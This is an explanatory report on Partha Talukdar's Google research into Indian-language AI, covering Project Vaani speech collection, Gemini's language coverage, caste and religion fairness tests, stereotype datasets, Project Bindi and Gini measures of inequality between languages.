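Better methods can only partly replace missing data. Project Vaani, which IISc runs with Google's support, has been recording speech across India since 2022. It finds speakers by starting with a list of districts instead of the usual list of languages, because the same language can sound different from place to place, depending partly on which other languages people speak nearby.

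Before recording in a district, the team gathers locally recognisable pictures of life there, according to Google's project page. Contributors then describe the pictures aloud in whatever language they like. Written prompts would require the organisers to pick a language beforehand and the speakers to be able to read it. Talukdar said on the podcast that some people had answered in endangered tribal languages that the team had never thought of collecting.

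Talukdar told ACM in 2023 that the aim was to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across all of India's districts and release everything for free. Progress has been slower on hours than on languages. In 2024 Businessworld reported 14,500 hours in 59 languages. By July 2025, according to Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* (2025), the public release had reached nearly 21,500 hours, about a seventh of the target, from 112,000 speakers in 120 districts and in 86 languages. Only 835 of those hours, or 4%, had been transcribed, although Talukdar had spoken of transcribing 10%. Transcripts matter because speech recognition systems learn mainly from recordings paired with text.

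A year later, Google's *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (2026) announced that Vaani had finished two phases and released data for 109 languages. It did not give the total number of hours, so it is unclear how far Vaani was from its original target.

Speech also became a larger part of the group's research. An early step in processing a recording is to identify its language, which is difficult when neighbouring languages sound alike. *Multimodal Modeling for Spoken Language Identification* (2024), which is on Talukdar's publication list, showed that a YouTube video's title, description and location help a program identify the language spoken in it.

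For text, *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) released professional translations in 123 low-resource languages from around the world. Talukdar was one of its 24 authors. The collection has 6.1 million translated tokens (words or parts of words), only about 50,000 per language, so the team had to choose its material carefully. One part contains sentences that together cover as many different words as possible, and the other contains whole documents on a wide range of topics. LLMs translated better when researchers retrained them on this material or included examples from it in their instructions to the models.

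### Indian languages in Gemini

Google's products now cover many more Indian languages than they did when Talukdar gave his interviews. In 2024, Gemini Live, the spoken version of the Gemini assistant, worked in nine, according to Google's *Bringing AI to every Indian across our products*. In July 2026 Google expanded Gemini Live to more than 25 languages and dialects, including Bhojpuri, Maithili and Sanskrit. Das (2025) reported in *Google brings Indic language AI to agriculture and healthcare* that the underlying model had already reached 29 by December 2025. Gupta had earlier said that Google was training Gemini to understand more than 100, according to Outlook Business' *Gemini Being Trained to Understand Over 100 Indian Languages*.

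Twenty-five languages is about a fifth of the 121 with more than 10,000 speakers. But the 22 official languages alone had 1.17 billion speakers at the 2011 census, so a product that covers most of them can reach the great majority of Indians. The languages still missing are mostly small, and small languages usually have the least data.

A list of supported languages also doesn't show how well Gemini handles each one. Google's 2026 announcement gave no accuracy figures for individual languages, and Gupta's claim that Gemini was the "best model, bar none" relied on the company's own tests. Google was more specific in 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 split Indian-language text into markedly fewer tokens than Gemini 1.5 did, which makes it cheaper to use. Four years earlier, the MuRIL team had found that multilingual BERT split such text into too many tokens. Neither announcement mentions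 Talukdar, and the public record does not show which of these changes came from his team.

There is also some disagreement about what is holding the remaining languages back. According to the joint commitment in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the barrier is no longer technology but the lack of a decision to invest in data and tests for every language. In 2024 Talukdar also saw a need for data, but he doubted that developers could reach thousands of languages by adding ever more of it to a single model. Google is still paying for research as well as data. In November 2026 it gave the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur $5 million for AI work that includes Indic languages, according to IANS's *Google's $5 million support for IIT Kharagpur* (2026).

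## Fairness for India: research and public views, 2022 to 2026

Most of Talukdar's research at Google concerns whether language technology works equally well for speakers of different languages. In 2022 he also began publishing on whether models treat social groups fairly. For example, a program might rate a sentence about Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, more negatively than the same sentence about Brahmins, who are at the top. A model could be equally fluent in Hindi and Tamil and still repeat caste stereotypes in both.

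### Fairness tests built for the West

Talukdar wrote *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022) with his Google Research colleagues Shaily Bhatt, Sunipa Dev, Shachi Dave and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran. They argued that most studies of bias in NLP examine Western social divisions and use Western data. Re-contextualizing fairness means rebuilding the tests and remedies for bias around a particular society's divisions, languages and values.

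The paper draws heavily on a 2021 study in which Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google, including Prabhakaran, interviewed 36 experts on Indian society and technology. In Google's *What drives Nithya Sambasivan’s fight for fairness*, Sambasivan argues that a general theory of algorithmic fairness cannot rest on Western populations alone. According to VentureBeat's *Building AI for the Global South*, she and her colleagues were concerned, among other things, that models in India fit too closely to people with rich digital records, who are usually middle-class men.

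Bhatt and colleagues took their axes of disparity, the social divisions along which people receive unequal treatment, from Sambasivan's study. Two are specific to India: caste, and region, which covers the ethnic and linguistic groups of the Indian states. The other four exist worldwide but take a local form: gender, religion, disability, and gender identity and sexual orientation. Christians, for example, are typically the majority in Western countries but make up 2.3% of India's population. The team left out class, which Sambasivan's study had included, because they thought it cut across the other axes.

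### Swapping a word, a name or a turn of phrase

Their main test changes only the name of the group in a sentence, so "Gujarati people love food" becomes "Kashmiri people love food". A sentiment model, which scores how positive a text is, rates both versions, and any difference in the scores must come from the group's name. The team used the default English sentiment model of Hugging Face, a popular library of AI software. They took 357 sentences from Indian news and magazines to test region, 1,050 for caste and 1,200 for religion. They drew as equally as possible on sentences about each group, so that the usual topics of articles about one group would not skew the result.

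The scores fell with the caste terms "Dalit" and "OBC" (short for "other backward classes", an official category of disadvantaged castes). For region, they fell most for Mizoram and Telangana and rose most for Rajasthan and Gujarat. For religion, "Muslim" and "Hindu" lowered the scores, while "Jain" and "Christian" raised them.

The result for religion does not fit a simple pattern of bias against minorities, because Hindus are India's majority. The same five researchers summarised the findings in a short companion paper, *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (2022). It gives "Muslim" as the example of a religious group with negative scores and leaves out "Hindu", which makes the findings seem to fit that pattern better than they do. The test covered only one small model, so it cannot show how common such biases were.

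A second test used 266 sentences containing 22 features of Indian English, each paired with a version that lacked the feature. Using "only" for emphasis, as in "I was there yesterday only", lowered the score sharply. Naming a person and then adding a pronoun, as in "my father, he works for a solar company", raised it. With about 12 sentences per feature, the team found no general pattern, but the model's scores did depend on how people spoke as well as on what they said.

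The test of personal names counted how many of the words that a model used to complete sentences about named people were linked to one gender. The researchers ran it on multilingual BERT and on MuRIL, the model from Talukdar's own group, first with 300 American names and then with 300 Indian ones. MuRIL seemed less biased than multilingual BERT with names such as Mary and John, but showed more stereotyped associations with names such as Rahul and Pooja. A developer who tested only with American names would have wrongly concluded that MuRIL was the less biased model. MuRIL had evidently learned more stereotypes from the same Indian text that had made it better at recognising names.

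### A list of Indian stereotypes

The team also built a dataset of stereotypes about regions and religions. They paired each group with words for jobs, behaviour, food, clothing and so on, and kept the pairs that appeared together in at least one sentence of a large collection of Indian news. Six annotators judged whether the pairs were stereotypes widely held in society, regardless of their own beliefs. The annotators were three men and three women. Two came from the north-east, two from central India, one from the west and one from the south. Three annotators judged each pair, and the team collected further judgements if at least two of them called it a stereotype.

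| Annotators who called the pair a stereotype | Region | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,083 | 692 |
| At least one | 473 | 604 |
| At least two | 86 | 229 |
| At least three | 15 | 52 |
| All pairs judged | 2,556 | 1,296 |

All six agreed on "Tamilian, mathematician" and "Marwari, business". Five chose "Jain, vegetarian" and "Muslim, butcher", and three chose "Muslim, terrorist".

The more annotators recognised a stereotype, the more often its two words appeared together in Wikipedia and in the Indian news collection. The team then gave models sentences with a gap, such as one about the work members of a group are most likely to do, and checked the five words each model ranked most likely to fill it. Recognised stereotypes appeared among these words more often than other pairs, apart from a slight dip for multilingual BERT at the highest level of agreement. MuRIL again produced more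 recognised stereotypes than multilingual BERT. The trend is fairly consistent, but the highest level of agreement includes only 67 pairs.

### The agenda and its critics

The paper ends with a three-part research agenda. The first part is to account for Indian society, which involves working with people who have experienced discrimination, collecting language from communities missing from the data, and studying people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, such as Dalit women.

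The second is to close the gaps in technology between languages. Biases may differ by language, and a remedy that works in Hindi could make a model worse in Tamil.

The third is to respect Indian values and law. India reserves a share of places in education and government jobs for historically disadvantaged groups, so a fairness method that required identical treatment of every applicant could conflict with established policy. Bhatt and colleagues argue that Indian ideas of fairness put more weight on repairing past injustice than the Western theories behind most fairness research do. This is the least developed part of the agenda, because they give no example of a model adjusted this way and do not explain how developers should choose when Indians disagree about what is fair.

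They acknowledge that their data is all in English, covers only two axes, and misses any stereotype that people do not state openly in print. They also tried to collect stereotypes about caste and gender identity, but the results were unreliable, possibly because the annotators did not know the affected communities well enough. They advise researchers to use the data to look for problems and never as proof that a model is free of bias.

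Some of the later criticism came from three of the 2022 paper's five authors, Dev, Dave and Prabhakaran, and their colleagues. In *Building Stereotype Repositories with LLMs and Community Engagement for Scale and Depth*, Dev, Jha and colleagues (2023) pointed out that annotators can confirm only the stereotypes they already know, so any list that depends on them will have gaps. They proposed asking communities directly and using LLMs to suggest stereotypes that the annotators might not think of.

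The reliance on English is harder to fix. *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations* (Malik, Dev and colleagues, 2022) found that biases in Hindi depend on the history and culture of the region where people speak it, so translating an English test would not be enough. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024), by a team including Bhutani, Robinson, Dev, Dave and Prabhakaran, still described fairness tests as largely limited to English. In response, the team built a stereotype dataset in several languages.

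Researchers elsewhere have taken up other parts of the agenda. *Akal Badi ya Bias* (2024) used field studies with rural and low-income women to examine gender bias in Hindi technology, and found that the women differed on what counted as bias. *IndiBias* (Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested combinations of identities and found more bias against most of them. *FairI Tales* (2025) widened the range of groups with a test that covers 85 Indian identity groups and 14 LLMs. The test is listed as *Indic-Bias* on AIKosh, the Indian government's data platform.

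### Project Bindi and working with communities

In December 2022, Google announced Project Bindi ("Biases in NLP models and Data for the Indian Context"), a project to find and reduce unfairness in publicly available NLP models. Inc42's *Google Launches ‘Project Bindi’ To Counter Social Biases In AI Models* quotes Sapna Chadha, a Google marketing executive, on its three dimensions. They are social context, gaps in technology, and culture and norms, essentially the three parts of the research agenda.

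Talukdar explained the reasoning on ACM Bytecast. India and the United States share some kinds of discrimination, such as by gender, but in India developers also need to test for and correct bias by caste and region. He thought they would struggle to predict these harms without the knowledge of communities that have long suffered from them. The team's failed attempt to collect caste stereotypes supports this view. Because working with communities is slow, Bindi was to combine it with LLMs, which can produce much more material.

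Dev and colleagues tried this combination in 2023. For scale, they gave two LLMs known stereotypes about nationalities and about Indian and American states, and had the models generate more. At least three people then checked each result, producing a set of about 8,000 pairs. For depth, they ran open-ended surveys in eight urban and suburban parts of India and collected about 2,000 stereotypes.

The two sets had no more than ten stereotypes in common. The LLMs covered over 170 countries but tended to produce broad claims, such as that Indians are vegetarian. People in India were more specific, describing Jains and Brahmins as vegetarian and Punjabis as non-vegetarian. The LLMs also produced a slur about how Indians smell, which nobody in the surveys mentioned and which probably reflects a Western view. The surveys covered about 1,000 identities, including castes, but they were expensive and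 would be hard to repeat in many countries.

This work closely matches Talukdar's description of Bindi, but he is not one of its authors and the paper does not present it as part of the project. Google's publications under the Bindi name are less substantial. Google Research's *BiNDI Summit 2023* (2023) describes a two-day meeting in Bangalore in October 2023, held with the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. In *Google for India 2022* (2022), Sanjay Gupta, then head of Google India, wrote that Google had given $1 million to help set up the centre and described plans to release open-source models for detecting and reducing bias. None of these publications reports that Bindi changed a Google product.

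### Caste and religious bias in newer models

The models in the 2022 tests are now obsolete, but later ones still show caste bias. According to The Living Library, *MIT Technology Review* reported in October 2025 that it had found such bias in GPT-5, which then powered ChatGPT, and in OpenAI's video generator Sora.

*AMBEDKAR* (2025) had models fill in blanks in sentences about Indian society. DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmins and rarely chose Valmikis or Chamars, two Dalit communities. GPT-4o also leaned towards the higher castes. The scoring is debatable. One sentence described a group whose physical power had made it India's nobility, and the researchers counted "Kshatriyas" as a biased answer. Kshatriyas are the traditional warrior caste, so a model could give that answer from ordinary historical knowledge.

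*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) provides a clearer measure. Its key questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is "cannot tell". A model scores above zero if it tends to guess in line with a stereotype. Some versions of the questions state a person's caste, and others only hint at it through typical characteristics. With hints, models with publicly available weights averaged 0.60 for caste, more than for any other kind of bias in the test. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.71. Two smaller commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, did much better, scoring 0.23 and 0.15. When the question contained the answer, caste made little difference to any of the models.

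The recent evidence on religion is more limited. *IndiCASA* (2025) tested small open models and found less religious bias than most other kinds of bias. Gemma-3 1B, the least biased model, scored 12.3 for religion and 17.1 for caste. Together, these studies suggest that caste bias has persisted through several generations of models, although it is weaker in some commercial ones. The models they tested were small, inexpensive or older, so it is not known how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

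### Measuring inequality between languages

In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022, formally published in 2023), Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar proposed measuring inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. Here, languages take the place of people, and a model's score in each language takes the place of income.

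For *n* languages, with the scores *y*₁ to *y*ₙ in order from lowest to highest, the coefficient is

G = (1/*n*) × [*n* + 1 − 2 × (*n* × *y*₁ + (*n* − 1) × *y*₂ + … + 1 × *y*ₙ) ÷ (*y*₁ + … + *y*ₙ)]

Suppose four languages have equally many speakers and a model scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in them. The scores add up to 1.6, and the weighted sum is 4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.0. This gives

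G = (5 − 2 × 3.0 ÷ 1.6) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.31

If the model scored 0.2 in all four, the coefficient would be 0, although the model would be useless in each. The coefficient also counts each language equally, so Bodo, with 1.6 million speakers, has the same weight as Hindi, with 692 million. The researchers therefore also reported two other measures. One weights the score in each language by its number of speakers, and the other gives higher scores to models that run fast and need little memory, because many users have cheap devices.

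Khanuja and colleagues tested MuRIL and two other multilingual models on four tasks, covering India's 22 official languages and English. Even for the best models, the Gini coefficient averaged about 0.76, higher than estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income. They took this as a sign of great disparity within a single region.

Most of that figure, however, comes from missing tests. Only three of the 23 languages had a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A model that did equally well in those three and scored zero in the other 20 would have a coefficient of 20 ÷ 23, or 0.87, and the reported values were 0.87 and 0.88. For question answering, which was tested in four languages, the same calculation gives 0.83, the reported value. In an appendix that counts only the tested languages, the coefficient ranges from 0.004 to 0.173.

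The true inequality probably lies between the two sets of figures, because models are likely to do worse in languages that nobody has tested. The lack of tests is also a kind of inequality, and the researchers' first recommendation was to create tests for every language.

They also examined how best to spend a limited budget for labelled examples. The table shows MuRIL's speaker-weighted score for recognising names, out of 100, when they trained it on examples from different languages. They used their own algorithm to choose the mix in the last column.

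| Examples | English only | Hindi only | Seven languages equally | Mix chosen by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.4 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| 5,000 | 65.4 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| 10,000 | 70.5 | not tested | 79.6 | 79.9 |

A thousand examples spread over seven languages gave better results than 10,000 in English. The algorithm did little better than an equal split, which is simpler. The paper reports that the algorithm gave the highest score in five of six cases, but the published figures, which include a second model, show it ahead of an equal split in only three, by at most 0.3 points.

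More recent models also perform unevenly across Indian languages. For *MINERVA-CULTURAL*, Singh, Nagrani and colleagues (2026) asked questions about local videos from 18 places, in the local language. They thank Talukdar for feedback and support, but he is not an author. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54% in British English, 42% in Hindi, 32% in Tamil and 28% in Telugu. People scored at least 93% in all four, so the Telugu questions were not much harder for humans. The formula above gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.11 for the five Indian sets (Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Indian English).

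A low coefficient can still hide unfairness among speakers of the same language. Khanuja and colleagues note that Hindi alone has 58 dialects and that its speakers also differ by caste, gender and religion.

### General intelligence and wider risks

The host of ACM Bytecast asked Talukdar whether language could be a path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. He did not answer directly, but said language has been important to recent progress because people have recorded much of their knowledge in it and because it lets them use AI without technical training.

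He had no doubt that LLMs do more than memorise. They can write about LLMs in the style of Shakespeare, for instance, although their training data would contain no such text. But he thought researchers still understood very little about how this ability to generalise works or how far it extends.

In his two ACM interviews, Talukdar did not discuss catastrophic risks from AI, the control of advanced systems or regulation. The 2022 fairness papers include a call for "value alignment", but the term there means fitting models to Indian ideas of fairness.
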